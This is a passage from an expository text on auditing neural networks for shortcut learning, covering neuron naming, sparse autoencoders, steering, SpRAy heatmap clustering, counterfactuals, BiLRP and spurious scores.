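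Neo and colleagues used GPT-4 to name the *attention heads* that activate these neurons. Attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones. The researchers gave GPT-4 passages in which a head was active and others in which it was not, and asked it to describe the difference. For instance, one head helped predict "as" in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as". They then asked GPT-4 to predict from the description alone whether the head would be active in new passages.

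For the largest GPT-2 model they tested, the average score was 0.575, where guessing would score about 0.5. Some descriptions were very good, but most heads were hard to predict even with varied text. Switching off a head lowered the probability of its word more in passages where the head was active, but the changes were small. Neo and colleagues also point out that they studied only the highest activations, so they would have missed a neuron that responds to something else at moderate levels.

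### The same image classifier with two sets of probe images

For images, researchers often use probe data in which people have labelled the objects. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained one network with two such datasets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). The network assigned photographs to 365 kinds of scene, such as "bedroom" or "corn field".

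NetDissect, one of the methods tested, names a neuron after the labelled object whose regions in the images best match the regions where the neuron is highly active. The score is the area where the two sets of regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover, and a neuron gets a name if its score exceeds 0.04.

| Neuron | Name from ADE20k (score) | Name from Pascal (score) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
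| 318 | computer (0.079) | TV (0.251) |
| 384 | washer (0.043) | bicycle (0.201) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |

Of the 123 neurons that got a name from both datasets, 60 got two very different names (69 by the count in the paper's appendix). Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether these neurons each respond to two concepts, but only 7 of the 69 were highly active for both. A more likely reason is that many of the names were a poor fit. A neuron can be named "tent" even if the area where it is active and the area showing tents overlap in only 4% of their combined area, and a small change in the images is then enough to make another object the best match.

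Explanations of whole classes also changed with the dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a model that predicts the network's output from the labelled objects in an image. With ADE20k, the main objects for a hockey arena were the grandstand, the goal, the ice rink and the scoreboard. With Pascal, they were "plaything" and "road". With Pascal, the explanation for "corn field" also included "dog". Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's, so an auditor using Pascal might report dogs as a shortcut that an auditor using ADE20k would never consider. Neither explanation can show whether the network relies on dogs, because both record only which objects accompany the network's answers.

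Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using probe data similar to the model's training data, and suggest a way to measure the similarity. They retrain only the network's last layer on the probe images to reproduce the network's own answers, leaving its internal activations unchanged, and then measure how often the retrained layer gives the original answer on new probe images. It did so for 75.7% of images with ADE20k, 63.7% with Pascal, and 89.3% for a bird species classifier whose probe images came from the same source as its training data. An explanation built from the labelled objects is unlikely to do better than the network's own activations, so a low figure suggests that the probe data are a poor match before anyone uses them to name neurons or concepts.

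### Concepts that are harder to learn than the answer

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" assumes that the network recognises toilets and showers and infers the room from them. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether this is plausible by training linear classifiers to detect the labelled concepts from a standard network's activations. They scored each classifier by average precision, which is high when images that contain the concept rank above those that don't, and adjusted the score for how common the concept is. The median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes.

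The network scored 43.3% on "bathroom". It scored lower on all five concepts that another method used to explain bathroom: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). For each of the ten scenes checked, the network scored lower on at least one of the top five concepts than on the scene itself. A network that is bad at identifying countertops seems unlikely to identify a room by them. But it might detect an object at an early stage and lose the information by the last layer, which is where these classifiers took their input. A low score is therefore a reason to doubt an explanation, though it does not disprove it.

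Long lists of concepts are also hard to use. People found 72% of the concepts present in an image when they had 8 to look for, and 57% when they had 32.

### Concept vectors and linear probes

Concept vectors also depend on the probe data. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted vectors for 32 concepts, such as "ceiling" and "rock", once with each dataset. The cosine similarity between a concept's two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, averaged only about 0.08. Yet both sets of vectors detected their concepts well within their own dataset, with mean AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88. Some of the difference between the vectors may be ordinary sampling variation, which one could measure by comparing vectors fitted to two random halves of the same dataset.

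Researchers use the same calculation to build detectors for language models. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of a model's activations, fitted to predict a property of the text, such as whether a statement is true or an answer is deceptive. Like any other classifier, the probe can learn a shortcut of its own.

Suppose two numbers in a model's activations matter. One is t, which is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The other is n, which is +2 for affirmative statements and −2 for negated ones. In the probe data every true statement happens to be affirmative and every false one negated. Many weights then give a perfect score, and the smallest ones that output +1 for true and −1 for false are 0.2 and 0.4:

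0.2t + 0.4n = 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.

For a true statement that contains a negation, the output is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.6, so the probe classifies it as false. It classifies false affirmative statements as true. It is right on all new statements like those in the probe data and wrong on all others.

If the probe data had paired truth with negation instead, the weights would have been 0.2 and −0.4. Both probes score perfectly on their own data, but their cosine similarity is −0.6, so they point in largely opposite directions. With all four combinations in the probe data, the only weights that fit are 1 and 0, and the probe detects truth itself. The model represents truth equally well in all these cases. Before trusting a deception probe, an auditor therefore needs to test it on cases that separate deception from the topic, wording and style that accompanied it in the probe data.

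### Sparse autoencoders depend on the seed

Probes need labelled examples of a concept that someone has already thought of. Sparse autoencoders don't, which has made them a common tool for examining current language models. An autoencoder turns the model's activations h into a much longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then reconstructs h from f:

f = ReLU(Wh + b), ĥ = Df + b′.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, D, b and b′ to make ‖h − ĥ‖² small while keeping the features sparse, either by penalizing the sum of f or, in "TopK" versions, by setting all but the k largest features to zero. Each column of D is a direction in the model's activations. Researchers then name each feature from its top examples, as they would a neuron.

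Sparse autoencoders can learn different features from the same model and data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, varied only the random seed. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. The same problem appeared in several layers of three models, and TopK autoencoders were less stable than those trained with a sparsity penalty. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

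Later work has found more agreement between independently trained autoencoders. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in another autoencoder trained independently. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually, but together they reflected structure that did reappear.

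For example, one autoencoder might describe positions on a map with four features that point north, south, east and west, and another with four that point north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west. Both dictionaries can describe every position, but even the closest features across the two have a cosine similarity of only 0.71. A step to the north-east activates two features in the first dictionary and one in the second. The features in the two dictionaries will therefore have different top examples, and so different names.

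An auditor who ignores the unstable features may miss a shortcut. Gerasimov and colleagues found that most of these features respond to rare details of spelling or format, and a shortcut can be such a detail, like the copyright tag on the horse photographs. A feature with little effect on average may still determine the model's output in the few cases where the shortcut is present.

### Sparse autoencoders depend on the data

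*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which covers three language models and four types of autoencoder, reports that more training data make the features more reproducible. Reconstruction of the activations responds differently to the amount of data and can be adequate with much less than people now use, so a good reconstruction score does not guarantee that the same features would appear again. Random samples were better for reconstruction and for interventions on the model. Samples selected for diversity often got better scores for how well automatic descriptions fitted the features, but they also shifted training towards unusually large activations. Someone who picks an autoencoder because its features are easy to name may therefore get one that represents the model less well.

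After training, the features that become active also depend on how the text is presented. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests 27 published autoencoders on 1,000 prompts. For every prompt, adding irrelevant context or a format wrapper changed the active features more, on average, than making small edits within the prompt. A feature named using isolated sentences may therefore behave differently when the same sentences appear in a long conversation.

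In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) tracked named features from one kind of text to another in GPT-2 small, a small, old model. The prompts had the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Munigety trained an autoencoder on 2,000 such prompts that used 16 names in total, and found for each name a feature that was strongly active when that name was the answer.

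These features still detected their names perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, when the prompts mentioned new places and objects or had a different sentence structure. The test was fairly easy, though, because the prompts that should not activate a feature did not contain its name. For names outside the original 16, the most active feature was never one of the ten that had been most selective. It was one of three others, including one that responded to Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. Someone who had tested only the first prompts would have missed these three features.

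The features' effect on the output transferred less well than their activations. Munigety removed each feature and measured how much the correct name's lead over the other name shrank in the model's raw scores. The average reduction was 0.89 on the original prompts and 0.42 with the new sentence structure. For the name Sid, the reduction fell from 0.85 to 0.08. These results cover one small model and one task, but they show that a feature can remain a good detector in new text while having much less effect on the output. By contrast, the attention head that contributed most to the answer was almost equally important in both kinds of prompt.

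### Testing a name by steering

A name based on top examples implies a prediction. If a feature represents disclaimers, strengthening it should produce more of them. Researchers test this by *steering*, which adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes:

h_steered = h + cŵ.

Here ŵ is the direction with length 1, and c sets the strength. A positive c amplifies the feature and a negative c suppresses it.

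Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that one steering run at a typical strength is not enough. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, the top examples of one feature suggested the name "AI self-disclaimer", for phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked the model about itself at five steering strengths and collected 96 answers at each.

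| Strength c | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer (%) | 3.1 | 72.9 | 87.5 | 34.4 | 0 |

Suppressing the feature reduced disclaimers, as expected from its name, but so did amplifying it. At +500 the model wrote in a contemplative voice instead ("I am deep in contemplation and introspection"). Testing only suppression would have seemed to confirm the name. But the evidence for a second meaning is weaker than it appears in the table, because only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering.

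A feature with a similar name in Google's Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. Moderately suppressing it reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97% to 61% and raised the share using a collective "we" from 6% to 100%. The text was as varied as normal. The name predicts the fall in disclaimers but not the use of "we", so it is accurate but incomplete.

Other names did better. In Llama-3.1-8B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had named a feature after encyclopedic talk about AI and its capabilities. Suppressing the feature reduced the share of answers to open-ended questions that contained related vocabulary from 97% to 40%. Answers about soup recipes, car engines and flat tyres had contained none of this vocabulary, but amplifying the feature put it into 50 to 80% of them. Most of the text remained fluent.

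Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen don't estimate how often names fail. They screened 50 features in Qwen and found no other convincing case, but strong steering damaged the model's text so much that they could easily have missed some. They also took the top examples from the models' answers to their prompts, and a broader collection of examples might have revealed the contemplative voice without steering.

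### Random directions as a control

Adding a large enough vector in any direction will disturb a model, so the effects of steering with a feature need to be compared with those of steering in other directions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used random directions that changed the activations by about as much as the features did. In Llama, 21% of the answers to everyday requests broke down when they suppressed three features at once, and 12.5% broke down when they suppressed one feature by the same total amount. None of the 120 answers with random directions broke down, so the damage depended on the particular directions and not just on the size of the change. In Qwen, however, random directions reduced the variety of the vocabulary by a third, exactly as much as suppressing the main feature did, so that loss is not evidence about the feature.

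The control also depends on a good measure of damage. The usual automatic checks detect very short answers and repeated words, but they missed the damage to Qwen's answers at +500, most of which recycled whole phrases. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen noticed this only when they measured how varied the vocabulary was.

### What to check before relying on a name

An auditor should start with several collections of probe data, including one that resembles the training data and one that resembles the data people will use the model on. At least one collection should contain cases where the suspected shortcut and the core feature point to different answers, because otherwise a concept vector can't separate the two. If a neuron or concept gets different names from different collections, the auditor should report every name and the data used to produce it.

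Ten of the 164,246 Quora questions are only 0.006% of the data, so the auditor should choose examples from the whole range of activations. One way is to divide the range into bands, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, and draw ten random examples from each. If a name fits only half the examples in a band, the chance that it fits all ten is about 0.1%. The auditor should also collect examples that fit the name and check whether they activate that part of the model, because the top examples can't reveal those that fit the name but don't activate it. Somebody who has seen only the name can then try to predict the activations for new examples, as GPT-4 did for Neo and colleagues.

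Researchers can test how easily annotators find names for any set of examples by mixing in top examples from random directions, without telling the annotators which are which. In the BERT study, annotators found names for the random directions as easily as for the neurons, so the names were no evidence that the neurons were special.

Finally, the auditor should test the name by changing the image. Suppose a part of the pneumonia network is named "metal token". Covering the token should lower the part's activation, and pasting a token into another X-ray should raise it. To test whether the network also uses the part, the auditor has to leave the image alone and set the part's activation to the value it has without a token. If the network uses the part, the predicted probability of pneumonia should change by more than it does after an equally large change in a random direction. Munigety's results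 suggest repeating this test on X-rays from another hospital, because the part may still detect tokens there but have much less influence on the diagnosis.

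## Searching for shortcuts that nobody has named

Many of the tests described so far start from a suspected shortcut, such as a network's use of the metal token on an X-ray. An auditor who has no particular shortcut in mind has to search for candidates. The simplest way is to compute heatmaps for some images and look at them one at a time.

### Reading heatmaps one at a time

A random sample of heatmaps can easily miss a rare shortcut. If an artefact appears in 1% of images, the chance that a random sample of 50 includes at least one of them is

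1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

The auditor would need 299 images for a 95% chance of drawing at least one with the artefact. A single odd heatmap is easy to dismiss, and a sample of 50 has only a 9% chance of including two or more images with the artefact. Sampling within one class helps if the shortcut is concentrated there, but the auditor still has to notice what the highlighted images have in common.

### Spectral Relevance Analysis

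*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) proposed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which automatically groups similar heatmaps within a class. A person then only has to inspect a few from each group.

SpRAy starts by computing a heatmap for every image in the class. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the model's output among the pixels by working backwards through the network. Each neuron has a share of the output, called its relevance, and LRP divides this among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

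Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ.

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, and the sum over k covers all the neurons that feed into j. For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 8 and received contributions of 3 and 1 from two neurons, those neurons get relevances of 6 and 2. The relevance scores of all the pixels add up to the model's output.

The next step is to shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, which makes the comparison faster and more robust. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a 20 × 20 grid and got similar results with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50.

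SpRAy then links each heatmap to the few that are most similar to it. In a matrix W, the entry for two heatmaps is 1 if they are linked and 0 otherwise. A second matrix, D, has each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the heatmaps form groups with no links between them, the matrix L = D − W has one zero eigenvalue per group. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so some of these eigenvalues are only close to zero. To estimate the number of groups, the auditor sorts the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and counts those before the first large jump, called the *eigengap*.

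For example, suppose there are six heatmaps in two groups of three, and each heatmap is linked to the other two in its group.

| Links between the groups | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| One | 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56 |

In both cases the largest jump comes after the second eigenvalue, which correctly indicates two groups.

Finally, a clustering algorithm groups the heatmaps, and a person looks at the images in each group. A two-dimensional map that places similar heatmaps close together can make this easier. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy by drawing such maps from the eigenvectors of the analysis.

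SpRAy can still miss very rare shortcuts. Lapuschkin and colleagues linked each heatmap to its log(n) nearest neighbours, where n is the number of images. For a class of 500 images, that is about six neighbours (using the natural logarithm), so a group needs at least seven members to be completely separate from the rest. An artefact in 1% of the class would appear in only five images, which might still form a loosely attached cluster but would be harder to find.

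### The copyright tag on horse photographs

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a popular collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a deep network first trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises small patches of an image statistically. They recognised horses about equally well, with average precisions of 81.6% and 80.5%.

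Their heatmaps were very different, though. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's often highlighted a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, because they came from the same online collection of horse pictures. Nobody had noticed this in the years researchers had used the dataset as a benchmark.

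SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horses:

- the horse and its rider
- the tag in upright photographs
- the tag in wide photographs
- hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding competitions

The tag appears in two groups, probably because its position on the grid depends on the shape of the photograph. The number of groups therefore doesn't always match the number of features the model uses. When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the photographs themselves, they did not find separate groups for the tag, because it covers few pixels and the clustering mostly reflected similar scenes and colours.

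They confirmed that the tag mattered by editing photographs. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse after they removed the tag, and it labelled a sports car on a meadow as a horse after they added one. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the deep network. The Fisher vector classifier probably relied on the tag partly because it computes separate features for different areas of the image, which makes it easy to learn that a pattern in one corner predicts the label.

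The deep network's heatmaps for aeroplanes are stronger evidence than the horse example that SpRAy can find an unknown shortcut. Inspecting the heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand had revealed nothing unusual about aeroplanes, but SpRAy separated a small group in which the network responded to the top and bottom edges of the image. The horse example doesn't show that SpRAy can find an unknown shortcut, because Lapuschkin and colleagues had already found the tag by reading heatmaps.

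The researchers had added these edges because the network accepts only square images. They filled the empty strips by repeating the pixels at the edge of each photograph, which usually produced plain blue strips when the photograph showed an aeroplane in the sky. Replacing these strips with random noise lowered the network's score for "aeroplane", and adding sky-blue strips to photographs of other things raised it. The aeroplane itself still mattered more than the strips in most cases, so this shortcut would have been hard to detect from the network's accuracy.

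An auditor can rank classes by their second eigenvalue to decide which to inspect first. A low value means that a class's heatmaps almost fall into separate groups. For the Fisher vector classifier, horses ranked first and boats second. The boat heatmaps showed that the classifier relied on the water and that parts of the boats counted against the label.

### How well SpRAy recovers the groups

The copyright tag was either present or absent, and it was common among horse photographs. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on harder cases, where they knew the shortcut and could check every label. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images for training and validation. In the versions split 49/1/1/49 by percentage, each of the two small groups had ten images.

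In the table below, Smiling is the set of faces with watermarks, and Follicles contains microscope images of rat ovaries. The Follicles task is to distinguish early follicles from growing ones by their layers of cells, and the shortcut is the follicle's size.

| Dataset | Shortcut | True size of the two small groups | Size according to SpRAy | Images SpRAy placed there correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
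| Squares | Background brightness | 10 and 10 | 10 and 11 | 100 and 82 |
| Smiling | Opacity of the watermark | 10 and 10 | 30 and 12 | 20 and 58 |
| Camelyon17 | Colour differences between hospitals | 10 and 10 | Not found, and 11 | 73 in the second |
| Follicles | Size of the follicle | 125 and 114 | 92 and 145 | 76 and 63 |
| Blond hair | Gender | 10 and 10 | No usable labels | – |

SpRAy worked almost perfectly for background brightness, which is simple and covers most of the image. It did much worse with the watermark, although this resembles the copyright tag. Every face had a watermark that differed only in opacity. Delzer and Bender think the small groups were also too varied for their heatmaps to form a consistent pattern. Gender was harder still, because a network has to infer it from many features, such as hair, eyebrows and the shape of the chin.

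Labels that are too inaccurate for correcting a model may still help an auditor discover what is wrong with it. SpRAy put 30 images of non-smiling faces in the group with bold watermarks, and six of them (20%) belonged there, whereas a random sample would contain 2%. An auditor who looked through the 30 images might notice the watermark, but a correction method that needs group labels would use 24 wrong ones.

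SpRAy also found groups that Delzer and Bender were not looking for. In Camelyon17, it separated out images with a black bar, all of which showed healthy tissue. In the blond-hair dataset, it often grouped photographs by background colour. These groups were distractions for Delzer and Bender, who wanted labels for a particular shortcut, but an auditor without one in mind would treat them as candidate shortcuts. Delzer and Bender did not test whether the networks' answers depended on the bar or the background.

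Finding the groups also took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, perhaps because the groups differed so much in size, so Delzer and Bender drew boundaries around clusters on two-dimensional maps. They had to try many settings. Heatmaps computed from an intermediate layer of the network worked best for Squares, while those from layers near the output were usually better for the other datasets. UMAP, a popular mapping method, separated groups clearly but tended to split large ones into several pieces, which could mislead someone who didn't know how many groups to expect.

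On the photographs of faces, heatmaps that were easy to interpret often produced poor clusters, whereas less readable ones worked well on Squares. Delzer and Bender could recognise good clusters because they knew the true groups, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge would have found the same ones. A SpRAy analysis that finds nothing suspicious is therefore weak evidence that a model has no shortcuts.

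### Internal features that drive a class

Instead of grouping heatmaps, an auditor can look for the internal features that contribute most to a class. In many classifiers, the last layer calculates the score for a class as

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b,

where hⱼ is the activation of feature j, wⱼ is its weight for that class and b is a constant. The contribution of feature j to one prediction is wⱼhⱼ. The auditor ranks the features by their contributions and looks at the images for which each one contributes most.

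Ranking photographs by a feature's contribution to the model's score can make rare artefacts much easier to find. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 photographs have a tag, and that one feature adds 10 to the score for "horse" when the tag is present and nothing otherwise. The 20 photographs with the highest contribution from that feature will all have the tag. A random sample of 20 would have an 82% chance of containing no tags.

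Ranking features by their average contribution can hide a shortcut. The tag feature contributes only 0.1 on average, so it ranks below any feature that adds 1 to the score of every photograph. Ranking features by their largest contributions avoids this problem. A shortcut can also be spread over many features, as gender probably is, and then no single feature may be enough to reveal it. The names people give the features still depend on which images they look at, as with any neuron.

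The auditor can use concept relevance propagation to see which part of an image a feature responds to. This version of LRP traces the output back only through chosen internal features. Delzer and Bender used it to compute their heatmaps for SpRAy.

### Counterfactual examples as a search tool

Bender and colleagues point out that attribution heatmaps can miss a model's sensitivity to an object's size, its position or the colours of the whole image, and can't highlight something that is absent. A counterfactual example can show any of these, because it is a complete image in which the feature has changed.

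The search works by generating a counterfactual for each image and asking a subject expert whether the correct label has changed. If it hasn't, whatever changed in the image is a candidate shortcut, like the watermark in the earlier example of smiling faces. The expert doesn't need to know the shortcut beforehand or understand how the model works.

Bender and colleagues generate counterfactuals with Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, which adjusts the image step by step towards the other class while a diffusion model, a type of image generator, keeps the result realistic. The adjustments follow the gradients of a smoothed copy of the classifier, because the original's gradients are more likely to produce faint noise. The program is designed to change only one feature at a time. When it makes several counterfactuals from one image, it blocks the changes it has already used so that each shows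 a different feature.

For a blond-hair classifier, some counterfactuals changed blond women into blond men. The classifier's answer changed to "not blond" although the hair had not changed, which pointed to gender as the shortcut. SpRAy had produced no usable labels for this shortcut. Training on the counterfactuals improved average group accuracy on this dataset more than any other method Delzer and Bender tried, which is some indirect evidence that the counterfactuals were informative.

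Counterfactuals may also be less affected by a shortcut's rarity than heatmaps of randomly chosen images. A generator could add a copyright tag to a photograph of a car to make a classifier label it "horse". Any car photograph could therefore reveal that the classifier relies on the tag, even if very few photographs in the dataset have one. This works only if the generator can draw the tag, which may be difficult if its own training images rarely include one.

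The share of counterfactuals that the expert accepts is called the *feedback accuracy*. If it is low, the classifier often changes its answer when the correct label has not changed. In the experiments by Delzer and Bender, a second model trained on balanced data replaced the expert. They generated four counterfactuals per image, so a person would have had to judge 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000 images. Someone who only wants to find candidate shortcuts could start with a small sample, but the experiments don't show how reliably people would do this.

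The same approach could help with text. A reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training, might give higher scores to answers that are long or have many bullet points. A heatmap over the words can't directly show the effect of length, because length is not a property of any one word. But an auditor can have a program make small edits to an answer until its score rises. If most of the successful edits only add padding, the auditor has reason to suspect that the model rewards length.

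### Searching for subsets where the model fails

A model's errors are often a better place to look for shortcuts than a random sample. If a model uses only the shortcut, every error is an example where the shortcut predicts the wrong label. In the 49/1/1/49 data, only one in fifty randomly chosen examples is of this kind.

A program can search for such failures by representing each held-out example by the model's internal activations, grouping similar examples, and reporting the groups with unusually high error rates. The auditor then looks for what the examples in each group have in common. Like SpRAy, this method needs enough examples to form a group, and the validation data for Squares had only four examples that contradicted the shortcut.

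The search also fails if no examples contradict the shortcut. If only horse photographs have a copyright tag, a classifier that relies on the tag gets all the tagged photographs right. Its errors include horses without a tag, but these don't show why it recognised the others.

Lapuschkin and colleagues found a similar limitation when they compared their two classifiers by accuracy alone. The largest differences were for classes such as birds, dogs and sheep, not for horses, boats and aeroplanes, where SpRAy had found suspicious behaviour.

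A real difference in performance between subsets can still suggest the wrong feature. Both classifiers found horses more often in photographs with hurdles, but the heatmaps showed that only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles. The deep network responded to the horse in mid-jump and the rider's knees.

A program that tries many subsets will also find some on which the model does badly by chance. If a model is 90% accurate, a random set of ten examples has a 1.3% chance of containing four or more errors, so about 13 of 1,000 such sets will contain that many even if the model uses no shortcut. The auditor should check each candidate subset on new examples.

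### Concept dictionaries

Another option is to describe images with a fixed dictionary of patterns and measure which patterns the model uses. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) propose such a method, DictXAI, in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which describes a model's internal activations, DictXAI describes the input, so the same dictionary can be used to compare different models.

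Given an input x and dictionary patterns dⱼ, DictXAI finds the amounts αⱼ that minimise

½‖Σⱼ αⱼdⱼ − x‖² + λ Σⱼ |αⱼ|.

The first part makes the combined patterns resemble the input, and the second keeps most of the amounts at zero. Whatever the patterns fail to reproduce becomes an extra pattern for that input, so the model still receives exactly the original image. An attribution method then scores the patterns instead of the pixels. For instance, one can subtract a pattern from the input and measure how much the output changes:

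Rⱼ = f(x) − f(x − αⱼdⱼ).

Schnake and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They added a mark to every training image of the digit 6, using a horizontal stripe, a dotted line or a small signature in separate experiments. They removed the dictionary patterns that overlapped most with the mark and trained new networks on the cleaned images. At best, the new networks scored within 0.7 percentage points of networks trained without the mark, when tested on images in which the mark no longer predicted the digit. This required removing 1.0 to 5.8% of the patterns.

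The dictionary could therefore separate the marks from the digits. But Schnake and colleagues used the known location of the mark to choose which patterns to remove, so they did not test whether someone could find an unknown shortcut this way. To find one, an auditor would have to look through the patterns with the highest scores for "6" and notice that one was a stripe.

A dictionary can also include properties that have no single location. In a second test, a network learned to tell narrow from wide heartbeat signals in electrocardiograms, with 95% accuracy. LRP highlighted the tall parts of the signal, which revealed little about how the network told the two classes apart. DictXAI used 300,000 patterns of known shape and width, and its scores showed that the network relied mainly on the wide ones. Width is the right reason here, but the same kind of score could expose a shortcut based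 on width. The dictionary must be broad enough to include the relevant property, and someone has to choose it.

### Models trained without labels

Many foundation models learn without task labels, so an auditor may have no class heatmaps to examine. The auditor can still examine which inputs the model treats as similar. If that similarity relies on a shortcut, the shortcut can affect every classifier that developers build on the model.

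Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, searched for such shortcuts by explaining why a model gives two images a high similarity score. Their method, BiLRP, divides the score among pairs of features, one from each image. If the highest-scoring pair connects the text in one X-ray with the text in another, the text accounts for at least part of their similarity score.

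One test of PubMedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images, used 535 X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection and 2,597 from the NIH. BiLRP, a method for explaining similarity scores, showed that the model judged pairs of COVID-19 X-rays to be similar because of written annotations. A classifier built on the model had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. It was right about every NIH image, but on the COVID-19 collection its accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly diagnosed the disease in 40% of the negative cases. The BiLRP analysis did not require knowing where the images came from, whereas comparing accuracies required separating the two sources first.

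Kauffmann and colleagues then examined three general image models. CLIP, which had learned to match images with text, connected two pictures of garbage trucks by their logos. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which had learned to recognise different crops of the same picture, connected them by the trucks themselves. In pictures of people holding fish, all three models responded to the people rather than the fish. To measure the consequences, Kauffmann and colleagues trained classifiers on the models' outputs and tested them on images where the artefact no longer predicted the class.

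| Model and task | Accuracy on the original images (%) | Changed test | Accuracy on the changed test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, types of truck | 85.0 | A logo on every image | 80.5 |
| SimCLR, types of fish | 82.2 | People in every image | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins, types of fish | 83.1 | People in every image | 75.6 |

The fish test also used a different selection of pictures, which may have been harder for other reasons. But a model trained with labels was generally more stable across the tests, so harder pictures are unlikely to explain all of the decline. The differences between the three models suggest that the training method partly determines which shortcut a model learns. Text helps a model match pictures with captions, and a person in the centre of a picture is likely to appear in several crops of it.

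BiLRP doesn't solve the problem of rare artefacts, because someone still has to choose which pairs to examine. The 535 X-rays in the COVID-19 collection form 142,845 pairs. If 1% of images contain an artefact, the chance that both images in a random pair contain it is about 0.01%. Starting with pairs that the model rates as unusually similar is therefore better than choosing pairs at random.

Some shortcuts don't show up even in a good heatmap. Kauffmann and colleagues found one in a simple detector of manufacturing defects. The detector compares a new photograph with the most similar photographs of undamaged products, adds up the squared differences between their pixels, and reports a defect if the total is large. The heatmaps mostly highlighted the defects, but part of the score came from the background.

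To find out why, they explained the score in terms of frequencies as well as pixels. High frequencies describe fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next. Much of the background's contribution came from this detail, which had nothing to do with defects. Many tiny differences can add up to a large total. With brightness measured from 0 to 1, a defect of 100 pixels that each differ by 0.5 adds 25 to the score, and 60,000 background pixels that each differ by 0.02 add 24.

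The detector therefore worked well only while the fine detail remained. When Kauffmann and colleagues switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out fine detail, the scores fell and the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector based on a neural network, also became noticeably less accurate.

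## Confirming a suspected shortcut

An auditor can find candidate shortcuts by searching a model's heatmaps or errors, and can use tests on the data alone to show that a candidate predicts the label. The auditor still has to find out whether the model uses it, most directly by adding the feature to inputs that lack it and checking whether the predictions change.

### The spurious score

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) defines a *spurious score* for this test. Suppose an auditor suspects that a pneumonia model relies on the metal token in the corner of an X-ray. The auditor takes X-rays that have no token and that the model does not classify as pneumonia, then pastes a token into each. The score is the fraction of these X-rays whose prediction changes to pneumonia. Adebayo and colleagues call a model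 "spurious" if its score is above 0.85, and "normal" if its score is below 0.1 for every class and every shortcut in their study.

These thresholds select clearly different models for an experiment, but they are not pass marks for an audit. A model with a score of 0.09 counts as normal, even though a token would make it diagnose pneumonia in 9% of the patients it would otherwise clear. The score also has sampling error. If 174 of 200 predictions change, the score is 0.87, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.82 to 0.91.

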